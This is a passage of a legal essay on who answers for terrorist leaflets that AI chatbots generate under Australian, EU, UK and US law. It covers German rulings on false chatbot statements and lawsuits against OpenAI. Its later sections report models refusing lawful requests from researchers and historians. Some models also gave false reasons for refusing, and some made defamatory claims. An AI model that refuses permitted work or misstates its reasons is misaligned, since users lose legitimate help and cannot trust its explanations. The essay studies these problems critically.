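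The draft also repeals the part of the 2021 Act that authorises industry codes and standards. If the final Act keeps this repeal, a general duty will replace the duties that name generative AI about a year after the bill receives royal assent. The Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) says that the general duty will apply to many generative AI services, including chatbots and image generators. But the express requirements to test models, and to write upload terms for model distribution platforms, would end unless the regulator included something similar in its guidelines. Australia could end up with higher fines but less specific requirements for terrorist material.

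The draft's one new power over AI tools themselves would let the regulator order app stores and search engines to stop offering or linking to an app built mainly to generate fake nude images. The draft has no equivalent power for a tool built to write terrorist propaganda.

### Objections and answers

The regulator published drafts of the standard before registering it, and the industry body Communications Alliance (2024) was among those that responded. Technology companies and privacy groups objected in particular that a duty to detect illegal material could force encrypted services to weaken their encryption. Under the final text, providers do not have to detect known pro-terror material if doing so would require them to build a systemic weakness or a new way to decrypt messages, or if it is not technically feasible. In either case, they must take appropriate alternative action.

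The duty of care met broader opposition. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* said the draft had weak safeguards for journalism and gave the communications minister too much power. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese defended the law as a way to make technology companies responsible for safety.

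The government added a category of excluded material to the version of the bill that went to the Senate, which the September draft lacked. Evidence to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) dealt with public-interest and religious material under that heading. According to an analysis from UTS (2026), a Sydney university, the risk assessments in the September draft were unlikely to cover risks to free expression, which are central to the EU's DSA. A provider could therefore record every propaganda leaflet its chatbot failed to refuse without having to count the history lessons it wrongly blocked.

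### The leaflet under Australian rules

| Arrangement | Under the current standard | Under the duty of care, going by the September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot | Weak safeguards: the provider must prevent and remove it. Strong safeguards: depends on the risk tier | Covered |
| Chatbot with web search | The same, unless search is the main purpose and the search code applies | Covered |
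| Chatbot with shared answers or user-made bots | The same, unless the service is mainly a social network | Covered |
| Bot that posts on a social platform | Outside the standard; the social media code applies | Covered |
| Downloadable model | No duty for the person running it; the site that distributes the model must act if it learns of the misuse | The site is probably covered, the private output is not |

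"Covered" here means the provider has a systemic duty to reduce the risk. The government intends the regulator to investigate individual items under the new duty only as evidence of a wider failure.

The standard does more about downloadable models than the EU or UK laws, but it has a gap. A service counts as a model distribution platform only if users can upload models to it. A developer that publishes weights only on its own website does not meet that condition, so it has none of the special duties, even if its model has no safeguards. If the developer puts the same weights on Hugging Face, the site's terms oblige it to reduce the risk of misuse.

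## The view that the provider answers for generated text as its own

Australia's standard and Britain's planned duties apply to generated text regardless of who counts as its author. Authorship does matter for liability, because the exemptions for intermediaries cover only other people's words. Some liability lawyers therefore argue that a provider is liable for a leaflet its chatbot writes, much as a publisher is liable for a pamphlet written by its own staff.

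German courts have accepted much of this argument in disputes over false statements. It has less effect on liability for terrorist material. A provider without an exemption has acted unlawfully only if another rule makes it responsible for the text, and most terrorism offences depend on what a person intended, knew or was prepared to risk.

### The EU exemptions and the neutral host

The DSA contains a liability exemption for each type of intermediary. Article 4 protects a company that only transmits data, as long as it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. Article 5 protects temporary copies if, among other conditions, the company does not modify them. A chatbot's provider can hardly use either exemption, since its system composes the information it sends.

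Article 6 protects a host from civil and criminal liability if it does not know about a user's illegal content, or acts quickly once it does. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Courts can still order a protected host to stop or prevent an infringement.

The EU's Court of Justice added a condition under the older directive from which the DSA took these exemptions. In *Google France* (2010), brand owners sued Google because advertisers had bought their trademarks as search keywords. The court held that a host keeps the exemption only if its role is neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive, with no knowledge of or control over the data it stores. Google did not lose its neutrality merely by charging for the service or setting its terms, but the court considered it relevant whether Google had helped draft the advertisements or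 choose the keywords. A year later, in *L'Oréal v eBay*, the court held that eBay could not claim the exemption for offers it had helped sellers present or promote.

If a host can lose its exemption for helping to word an advertisement, it ought to lose it for writing a whole page. Control is enough under the test, and the provider built or chose the system that picks the words, so it doesn't matter that its staff usually don't know what the chatbot wrote.

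In most cases a court would not need the test, which separates neutral hosts from active ones when the information came from a user. Recital 18 of the DSA already excludes information that came from the provider itself from the liability exemptions. The test matters more when a user pastes in a finished leaflet. Fixing its spelling is probably neutral, but rewriting it to win over more readers looks a lot like what eBay did for its sellers.

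Even if Lorente and Gardhouse are right that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts, Article 6 would protect OpenAI only for those prompts. OpenAI would then have a host's duties but would lack a host's protection for the text ChatGPT generates.

### German rulings on chatbot statements

In August 2025 the Grok account on X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly relied on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which denied receiving any. The Hamburg regional court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). The judges held that xAI was responsible for the statements as operator of the account, and that by presenting them there it had at least adopted them as its own. They did not accept AI authorship as an excuse. If anything, they expected users to give Grok's statements extra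 weight, because the account presents them as fact-based.

The order is a fairly weak precedent. heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes it as a temporary injunction, and the court issued it without a hearing after xAI had submitted nothing on the facts. The doctrine of "adoption" also concerns other people's words, so the judges did not have to decide whether the text was xAI's own from the start.

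A Munich court did decide that point, in a case about the AI summaries above Google's search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the summary produced by a search for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary attributed dubious practices to them after confusing them with unconnected businesses. On 28 May 2026, the court treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google's system had worded and organised the answer itself, no linked page contained the supposed connection, and only Google could influence the system (LG München I, 2026). The court therefore denied Google the exemption in Article 6(1), because Google had not acted only as a host.

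Google argued that readers could check the links. The judges replied that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. They also worried that if Google were exempt, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the accusation. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

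The Munich judges were willing to consider that Google might only have to check a summary after a complaint, but they didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained both by email and through Google's form.

In a third case, reported by Eckert (2026) in *Liability for AI*, the chatbot on a cosmetic surgery clinic's website gave the clinic's two managing directors specialist titles they did not hold. On 12 May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. According to the law firm CMS, the clinic would have been responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question of attribution for all of Germany.

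### How far defamation reasoning carries over

In attributing the text to the provider, the Munich court relied on who worded the answer and who controlled the system. Both points apply to a leaflet generated in a private chat just as they do to a search summary. The Hamburg court's reasoning is narrower, because xAI had displayed the post on its own public account. It is harder to say that a company has publicly presented a leaflet in one user's chat window as its own.

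The remedy in these cases does not transfer well to criminal law. All three courts granted orders to stop, and the Munich court noted that German law requires no fault for such an order against a company that has caused an infringement. A criminal court could not convict anyone on that basis.

The facts also differ. Google's system made up an accusation in response to a search for a publisher, whereas a user who asks for a leaflet urging an attack gets roughly what they asked for and is its only reader. A defamed company can enforce a right of its own, but a leaflet that calls for attacks on the public in general has no obvious claimant until someone acts on it. If the leaflet named a target, that person might be able to obtain an order much as Campact did.

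### The offences in EU law

Under Recital 17 of the DSA, the exemptions only establish when a provider cannot be liable. Whether it is liable depends on other EU or national law. In the Google case, that law was the German Civil Code. For a terrorist leaflet, it is mainly criminal law, and the starting point in the EU is Directive 2017/541.

Under Article 5 of the directive, a person commits public provocation by making a message available to the public with the intent to incite a terrorist offence, if the message advocates such an offence and creates a danger that somebody will commit one. A provider that trained its model to refuse requests for such messages has no such intent, and a private answer is not made available to the public. Soliciting recruits, an offence under Article 6, also requires intent.

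Training is a separate offence under Article 7. It requires instruction in weapons or other methods for the purpose of terrorism, by someone who knows that the recipient means to use the skills for that purpose. A provider may be quite sure that a few of its millions of users have violent plans without knowing what any particular user intends. Article 7 would fit a company whose staff had read the conversation, understood the plan and let the answers continue.

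The directive's recitals require intent for every element of these offences, though a court may infer it from the circumstances. National law can be stricter. In German criminal law, for instance, intent ordinarily includes accepting a result one foresees as possible. A prosecutor might argue that a provider has accepted its safeguards' failures because it knows they sometimes happen. The provider's money and effort spent on preventing those failures would be good evidence that it has not accepted them.

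Countries must also be able to hold a company liable when someone in a leading position commits one of these offences for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision by such a person lets a subordinate do so. In either case, a human being has to commit the offence.

### UK offences and recklessness

British law is stricter because two of its main offences, encouraging terrorism and disseminating terrorist publications, cover people who are reckless about encouraging others as well as those who intend to (Terrorism Act 2006, sections 1 and 2). In English criminal law, recklessness broadly means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it.

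A chatbot provider is aware of the risk, since companies test for it. Whether it is unreasonable to run the service anyway would depend on how often the safeguards fail, what the provider did about known failures, and how useful the service is otherwise. A company with strong filters would have a good argument that it acted reasonably, unlike one that dropped its filters after its own tests showed the model writing propaganda freely. Even then, a defendant accused only of recklessness can argue that the statement did not express its views or have its endorsement, and that this was clear in the circumstances. Published rules against extremist content would support that defence.

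The training offence in section 6 of the Terrorism Act 2006 applies only if the trainer knows that the recipient intends to use the skills for terrorism. The weapons training offence in section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000 does not require this knowledge, but the accused has a defence if their purpose had nothing to do with assisting terrorism. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot would normally have this defence.

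Prosecutors must prove the defendant's own state of mind, so the Online Safety Act's rule on inferring intent from whoever controls a bot does not help them.

### The Independent Reviewer's analysis

The most detailed study of these offences is *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) by Jonathan Hall, a barrister who reported to Parliament as the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. He divided people into end users and those "upstream", including anyone else who creates, trains or distributes a model, and found that people upstream would rarely be liable for propaganda.

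In Hall's view, someone who trains or distributes a model does not appear to be the "publisher" of the text it later generates, so section 1 is unlikely to apply. Section 2 covers providing a service that lets others obtain a terrorist publication, but he takes this to mean publications that already exist. These readings are convincing for a model developer but less so for a provider, whose servers deliver the finished text to the user, because section 2 also covers sending a publication electronically. A prosecutor could argue that the publication exists by the time it is sent, although proving the provider's state of mind would remain a serious obstacle.

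Hall then considered the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to encourage or assist someone else's crime even if the crime never happens. One version of the offence requires intent, and another requires only a belief that the crime will happen. Parliament excluded the encouragement and dissemination offences from the belief version, so a provider who merely believes that users will generate illegal leaflets does not commit this offence by helping them. Hall noted that Parliament had not excluded some other offences, including possession of information useful to terrorists and support for banned organisations, and called the position inconsistent.

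Hall thought it "highly doubtful" that the creator of a model has a duty to act when it learns of misuse. English law sometimes requires people to deal with a danger they have created, a rule that comes from a case about a dropped cigarette, but Hall knew of no precedent for applying it to a tool that produces speech, such as a word processor.

The largest gap Hall identified concerns private conversations. When only the user sees a chatbot's replies, none of the offences about statements and publications applies, however inflammatory the conversation becomes, because no text reaches another person. The maker of a chatbot designed to radicalise lonely people would therefore not be assisting an offence of that kind. If other users can see the output, Hall expected prosecutors to struggle to prove that the person who typed the prompt could predict it. That difficulty is smaller with the leaflet,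 since a user who asks for a call to violence knows roughly what the chatbot will write.

Hall considered the law on attack instructions generally adequate. The offence of possessing such information can also apply to a chatbot's answers, and someone who designs a model to help with attacks commits several offences. A model specially adapted to give attack-planning advice could itself count as information useful to a terrorist, even though a user must still ask it questions to get that advice.

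Hall doubted that a broader offence could work. Courts can treat a result as intended if the defendant knew it was virtually certain, and a company with millions of users may be virtually certain that one of them will generate terrorist content. An offence based on that kind of intent would criminalise the makers of every general model. He preferred an offence, modelled on the law against hacking tools, for programs specifically designed to do harm. He would also define that harm as stirring up hatred, because prosecutors could rarely prove that someone had designed a program to produce the narrow class of material that terrorism law covers. The chatbot offence the House of Lords proposed in 2026 was much wider.

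Hall's position seems to have softened. In 2024 he called for new laws that could deter "the most cynical or reckless online conduct" (Irish Examiner, *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*). A year later he reported that he knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation and saw little evidence that the existing problem required legislation. He still thought there might be some benefit in acting early.

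### Section 230 and the "information content provider"

In the United States, the argument over authorship depends on the wording of Section 230. The statute protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. It defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

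Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, sets out the straightforward reading that the chatbot is the content provider, so the company behind it has no protection under Section 230. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees. Justice Neil Gorsuch apparently does too. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that he remarked during a Supreme Court hearing that text an AI composes goes beyond choosing or analysing content. However, a judge's comment at a hearing has no legal force.

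Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people assemble their sentences from words and patterns they have met before, yet are still liable for libel. The article uses this point to answer the usual objection that a model only rearranges what other people wrote.

American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* places more weight on the user, since the output depends largely on the prompt. This is a fair description of how chatbots work, but it is a weak defence because the words "in whole or in part" allow the user and the company to both be responsible for the same text. Courts have also asked whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If a user types one line and the model supplies the call to violence, it is hard to see how the provider has not done so.

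Some lawyers still expect Section 230 to protect AI providers. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that the protection extends to generative AI, which it compares to content-neutral algorithms that merely deliver what users post. The comparison suits a chatbot that quotes a web page better than one that writes a leaflet. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts have tended to extend Section 230 as far as possible. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to expressly exclude AI output from the protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

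The courts may be moving the other way. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the first stage of a case. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled, in litigation against social media companies, that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, object that the law's main value lay in ending bad cases early. The ruling binds federal courts in California, where many AI companies are based.

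### Anti-terrorism statutes and free speech

The Anti-Terrorism Act lets US nationals injured by international terrorism sue for three times their losses. Since 2016 they have also been able to sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to the attacker, if a designated foreign terrorist organisation committed, planned or authorised the attack.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services, recommended its material and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding an attack requires conscious and culpable participation in it, and found that the companies had treated the group's material like any other content. Crowell & Moring discuss the case alongside Section 230,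 but the court decided it on the meaning of aiding and abetting, so the ruling would help a chatbot provider even if Section 230 did not.

How much it would help is uncertain. A provider that knows only that some of its users are terrorists is in much the same position as Twitter was. But a chatbot does more for an attacker than a recommendation system that treats all videos alike, because it writes a new text for that person's purpose. Plaintiffs will therefore say that the comparison with a passive service fails. The provider can answer that no employee knew about the conversation, and that a company cannot consciously take part in something nobody there has noticed. That answer would be much weaker if a moderator had reviewed the account and left it open.

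Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, including the two statutes that forbid material support for terrorism. One requires the supporter to know or intend that the help is for a terrorist crime. The other forbids knowingly giving support to a designated foreign organisation, and that support can include training, expert advice or other services. Under this second statute, the supporter must know of the designation or of the group's terrorism, but need not intend to further any violence. A provider that knowingly kept an account open for such a group could therefore be prosecuted even if the group used it only for translations, but a provider that did not know who the customer was would lack the required knowledge.

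The First Amendment sets a further limit. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of violence only if it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A leaflet that praises one attack and urges readers to carry out another at some unspecified time may well be protected, even if its author hands it out in the street.

Instructions have less protection. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its legal argument, that it intended to help murderers, and a chatbot provider would not concede this.

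### Lawsuits over chatbot output

American plaintiffs have mostly avoided the terrorism statutes and sued under negligence and product liability law, where they do not have to prove that the company intended harm. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide, as an example of claims about a chatbot's design and operation instead of publication. Judge Anne Conway found in May 2025 that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that free-speech protections barred the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

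In the same month, a Georgia court dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT in *Walters v. OpenAI*. OpenAI won under ordinary rules on fault and damages, without needing an exemption, partly because of the warnings it gives users.

Several newer suits follow violent attacks. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of two people killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in May 2026 for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other claims. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports her allegation that ChatGPT advised the attacker, which OpenAI denies. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) objects to the word "advised", because ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan.

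OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi responded in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). That month an injured victim of the same attack filed her own suit (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*).

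A larger group of cases concerns Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people in February 2026. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that seven victims' families sued in California in April, claiming that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous. The province is now a plaintiff too. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the attacker's conversations sealed, except for operational detail and some identifying information (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*).

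Four days later OpenAI moved to dismiss the cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the victims and families allege both negligence and aiding and abetting. OpenAI denies any duty to warn the police and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says the attacker received more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help.

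Either side could use those figures. They are good evidence that OpenAI did not want to assist, which matters most for aiding and abetting. But the system's 1,800 refusals also gave the company many warnings about the user, and a negligence claim can succeed on what a company should have known.

Other suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of people who then killed or planned to kill a relative. Courthouse News reports that in April 2026 a federal judge issued a procedural ruling letting one of these suits continue alongside a related state case. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, over a North Carolina woman's alleged plan to murder her husband. None of these rulings holds a provider liable for an attack, and a decision on the Florida or Tumbler Ridge motions would be the first real test of that liability.

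### Two replies to the argument from authorship

One objection is that the user is the real author, just as the person who dictates a letter, not the typist, is responsible for it. The comparison suits translation, and Hall likewise treats a person who has a model translate a terrorist magazine for circulation as the one committing the offence. It does not suit text for which the model supplies the arguments, slogans and tone, because a typist supplies none of these. The user may still be more blameworthy, because only the user wanted the result, but that does not make the user the author.

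The other reply is that a provider liable for every sentence regardless of fault would have good reason to refuse anything near the subject of terrorism, including requests from historians and novelists. Google made a similar prediction in Munich and failed to support it, but that does not prove the prediction wrong. However, this reply applies only to strict liability, and the terrorism offences require fault. The German orders come closest to strict liability because they require no fault, but they concern particular statements about particular people.

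The Munich court's idea of a duty to check after a complaint might be a workable compromise for public statements. It would do little about a private leaflet, since only the person who asked for it has seen it.

### The leaflet: user, provider and model developer

For a leaflet that stays in a private chat, the likely position is as follows.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | No provocation offence until they make it public | Possible offence if they keep it in order to distribute it | Probably protected speech, unless they are working for a designated foreign group |
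| Provider | No exemption, but no offence without intent | No offence on Hall's reading; otherwise depends on recklessness | Section 230 doubtful; the main risk is a negligence or design claim if an attack follows |
| Model developer | No offence without intent | No offence unless it built or adapted the model for terrorism | The same rules as for the provider, but a weaker link to the user |

The provider's responsibility for the call to violence changes little when the model uses web search, because the model still writes that text. The provider has a better claim to protection for links and quotations from other people's pages, although the Munich ruling suggests that it loses that claim once its system generates its own conclusions from them.

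If the user shares the leaflet, they become the obvious person to prosecute, because they chose to publish it and knew what it contained. The TCO Regulation's removal orders can still apply to the provider for the shared page. But because its own model generated the text, a court might refuse the provider the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, leaving it with the duties of a host without the protection. A court could avoid this by treating the user's decision to publish as a new act of providing the information, which seems the better solution where the provider did nothing to promote the page.

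When a user creates a bot, the provider's exemption from liability may cover the creator's instructions but not the leaflets the bot generates. If those instructions call for propaganda, the creator is at more risk than the provider, because the instructions show the creator's purpose.

The argument that a provider is the author of generated text is strongest for Grok's public posts. Under the Hamburg court's reasoning, a leaflet posted by the Grok account would be xAI's own statement, and it would reach the public, as the encouragement offences require. A prosecutor would still have to show that someone at xAI meant to encourage terrorism or, in Britain, was reckless about doing so. The user who tagged Grok and asked for the leaflet would be easier to convict.

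When someone runs a downloaded model at home, there is no provider, and the developer may not know that the user exists. Hall thought a person who trained a model for release on somebody else's platform was unlikely to be guilty of assisting what a stranger later did with it. He made an exception for models specially adapted to give instructions for attacks. That exception probably would not cover a developer who removed a model's safeguards for general use, even if propagandists then preferred that model to all others.

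## The view that extension would suppress lawful speech

A chatbot that refuses to write a terrorist leaflet suppresses almost no lawful speech. Civil liberties groups worry more about lawful requests that resemble that one, such as a historian asking for a translation of an old pamphlet or a content moderator asking what a slogan means. If a provider can be fined for writing the leaflet but faces no penalty for refusing these other requests, it has a reason to refuse them all, as it would under strict liability.

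At scale, even a low error rate can block many lawful requests. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests that touch on terrorism, and 100 of them are for real propaganda. A filter that catches all 100 but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest turns away about 10,000 lawful requests. Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportions, but requests for propaganda are probably a small minority.

### The Fundamental Rights Agency's study

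The most detailed evidence on how a terrorist-content law affects lawful speech is *Regulating online terrorist content*, a study of the TCO Regulation that the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) published on 22 January 2026. Between July 2024 and January 2025, FRA staff interviewed 62 practitioners and experts for about 90 minutes each on average. The interviewees, all anonymous, were officials who apply the regulation, employees of hosting companies, and specialists from civil society and universities. FRA also did limited desk research on the 27 member states and obtained information from Europol, the EU's police agency.

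Most interviewees, including a majority of the officials, wanted a clearer definition of terrorist content. They had most trouble with "glorification", which can be hard to distinguish from a radical but lawful opinion. Some said their national law had no such concept and they would not know how to apply it. The definition comes from criminal law, where a court has time to examine a defendant's intent, but officials use it to make quick administrative decisions. Several said the uncertainty made them cautious, so they issued orders only in clear cases.

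Hosts have less reason to be cautious about deleting. They must carry out a removal order before they can contest its reasoning, and smaller ones tend to trust the authorities. One interviewee saw "no legal risk for platforms if they over-censor". A host may also delete doubtful posts to avoid receiving orders, which can lead to a formal finding that it is exposed to terrorist content. Interviewees also described outsourced moderators who have 10 to 20 seconds per item and a limit on how many they can pass to a specialist.

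About 84% of the removal orders sent through Europol's platform up to March 2025 concerned jihadist content, and about 13% concerned right-wing content. Some imbalance is to be expected, since jihadists accounted for 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, including the most lethal, according to FRA. Interviewees said the imbalance also arises because officials rely on lists of banned groups, which are mostly jihadist, and because right-wing propaganda often uses memes and jokes that are hard to classify.

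FRA concluded that Muslims and Arabic speakers are more likely to have lawful posts removed, while far-right material often escapes scrutiny. Companies' own moderation contributes to this. In 2021 Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results because it resembled the name of a listed terrorist group, although it also names one of Islam's holiest sites. Interviewees said some people in affected communities had stopped posting about certain subjects because they feared losing their accounts or attracting the authorities' attention.

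The agency recommends that the European Commission consider revising the definition, including the reference to glorification, and let hosts challenge a doubtful order before they delete anything. It wants authorities to check their orders and referrals for discrimination and give more attention to right-wing terrorist content. Hosts would have to tell users why they removed a post, even if the users didn't ask. The agency also wants another evaluation once people have used the regulation's remedies, since it found no court challenge to a removal order by the end of 2024.

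Interviews are good evidence of how people understand a rule and what it encourages them to do. The officials' complaints about the definition are especially credible because a vague definition gives them more power. But interviews cannot establish how many lawful posts hosts deleted, or how many of those deletions the regulation caused. The agency does not present its interviewees as representative, and some of the most relevant hosts refused to take part. The lack of court challenges could mean that officials made few mistakes, or that users did not know they could object.

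The study discusses AI only as a tool for moderating what people post, so its findings apply to chatbots by analogy. The analogy is fairly good for vague definitions and one-sided penalties, which would affect a chatbot provider much as they affect a host, but it is weaker for remedies.

### Refusals before anything is written

When a host deletes a post, the user knows what it contained, can complain, and may get it restored. If a chatbot refuses to translate something, the translation never exists, so a court deciding whether the refusal was wrong would have the request but no translation to examine or order restored.

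The user may not learn the reason either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 study of how models word their refusals, includes 144 refusals by OpenAI's older GPT-4o that gave no explanation, 72% of them in identical words. Newer models give reasons more often, but the reasons may be false. In tests by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes claimed that it could not write protest flyers against any political leader, but it wrote all five requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

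Explaining a professional reason for a request may not make a model more likely to answer. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that four small open-weight models refused harmless questions more often when the user first claimed a position of authority. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers used models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, although the researchers had explained who they were. Some refusals cited a rule against content that glorifies violence. The models almost always refused when the interviews contained slang, including a racial slur that speakers had not meant as an insult.

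People trying to leave an extremist movement may be the worst affected. To get useful help, they may have to describe what they believed and did in the movement's own vocabulary, which a crude filter flags. A journalist who gets a refusal can try another tool, but someone who was already reluctant to ask may give up. No figures seem to exist on how often this happens.

A refusal is less severe than a deletion in one respect, because the user can still write and publish the text without the model. That freedom is less useful to people who depend on the model to translate or to write clearly. The Oversight Board points out that one model can underlie many products, so a restriction in the model can affect all of them.

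### How often models refuse lawful requests

The broadest recent measurement is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 its researchers sent ten commercial models seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten countries or territories, and collected 13,524 responses. They counted evasive answers, such as a satirical poem with no criticism, as refusals. On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about places that tolerate such criticism, such as Chile and Japan, but 34% for places that punish it, such as China and Thailand. Refusal rates varied widely by model. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the first group of places and 59% for the second.

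Two of the seven requests come closer to terrorist content: one for an argument that violence against an authority is justified, and one for a satirical poem depicting or endorsing such violence. The models refused more than 90% of these requests for both groups of countries. Not all of these refusals were mistakes, since some answers could be illegal in some places. But much political philosophy concerns when violence against a ruler is justified, and in the United States most such answers would be protected speech.

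The Oversight Board tested the underlying models with the cloud companies' extra safety filters switched off, so the rates in consumer chatbots may differ. It also sent its requests from an Australian internet address, when Australia's duties on generative AI already applied. Because it did not run the same test from another country, the results do not show whether those duties made any difference.

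Refusals on controversial subjects in general have become less common. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, put 64 lawful but controversial requests to each of eight models and found fewer refusals than in 2024. Most of the models were more likely to set out an argument in the abstract than to write it as a social media post. FIRE, an American free-speech group, reports figures from the think tank's earlier rounds, in which refusals fell from more than 40% to about 25%. Those rounds covered subjects such as transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19, so they may be weak evidence about extremism.

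*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek declined to repeat some Wikipedia passages, in one case because the passage contained derogatory stereotypes. An article about a terrorist group has to describe the group's message, just as an article about prejudice has to describe the prejudice.

The evidence on unequal treatment is mixed. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused simulated users with conservative profiles 1.6 times as often as those with liberal ones. It refused Indigenous users most often, 43% of the time, rising to 72% when the subject was Gaza. The newer Llama 4 Scout refused White users most often, but only 11.9% of the time. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusals to produce harmful text about a group were most common when the group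 was Jews or Muslims. Models may therefore treat groups differently without repeating the pattern that FRA found among hosts.

A biology test suggests that refusing more requests does not necessarily make a model safer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ mainly in how dangerous the biological target is. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The paper also uses Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that refuses all the risky requests and none of the harmless ones scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no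 better at detecting risky requests.

These studies cover related subjects, mostly how models behave under their providers' own rules. They show that models already refuse many lawful requests, but not how many more they would refuse under a legal duty.

### Private chats and general monitoring

The privacy objection is that providers would have to monitor private conversations to find terrorist content in them. Article 8 of the DSA bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or a general obligation to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still require a company to deal with specific illegal content.

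The TCO Regulation contains the same ban on general monitoring, but some of FRA's interviewees thought the Regulation undermines that ban in practice, because authorities expect results that are hard to achieve without scanning everything. A duty to prevent a chatbot from writing propaganda could undermine the ban in the same way, even if the duty did not mention monitoring.

How serious the intrusion is depends on the method. A provider can train a model to refuse the leaflet without anyone reading users' conversations, and the model has to process every request anyway. An automatic filter can check a request without recording the result. The intrusion is much greater if the provider stores flagged conversations, shows them to staff or reports them to the police. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and sometimes crimes they have committed, and someone leaving a violent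 group may have to mention all three.

Article 8 may protect these conversations less than it seems to, because it applies to intermediaries. If a provider is the author of its chatbot's replies, a legislature could perhaps require it to check every reply without breaching the article. Article 8 would be more likely to protect the user's requests if, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, ChatGPT hosts them. But a reply often cannot be assessed without the request, so a duty to check replies would usually mean reading the requests too. The rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still apply. Article 8 also limits only what authorities can require, and does not stop a provider from monitoring chats voluntarily.

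### Replies to the objection

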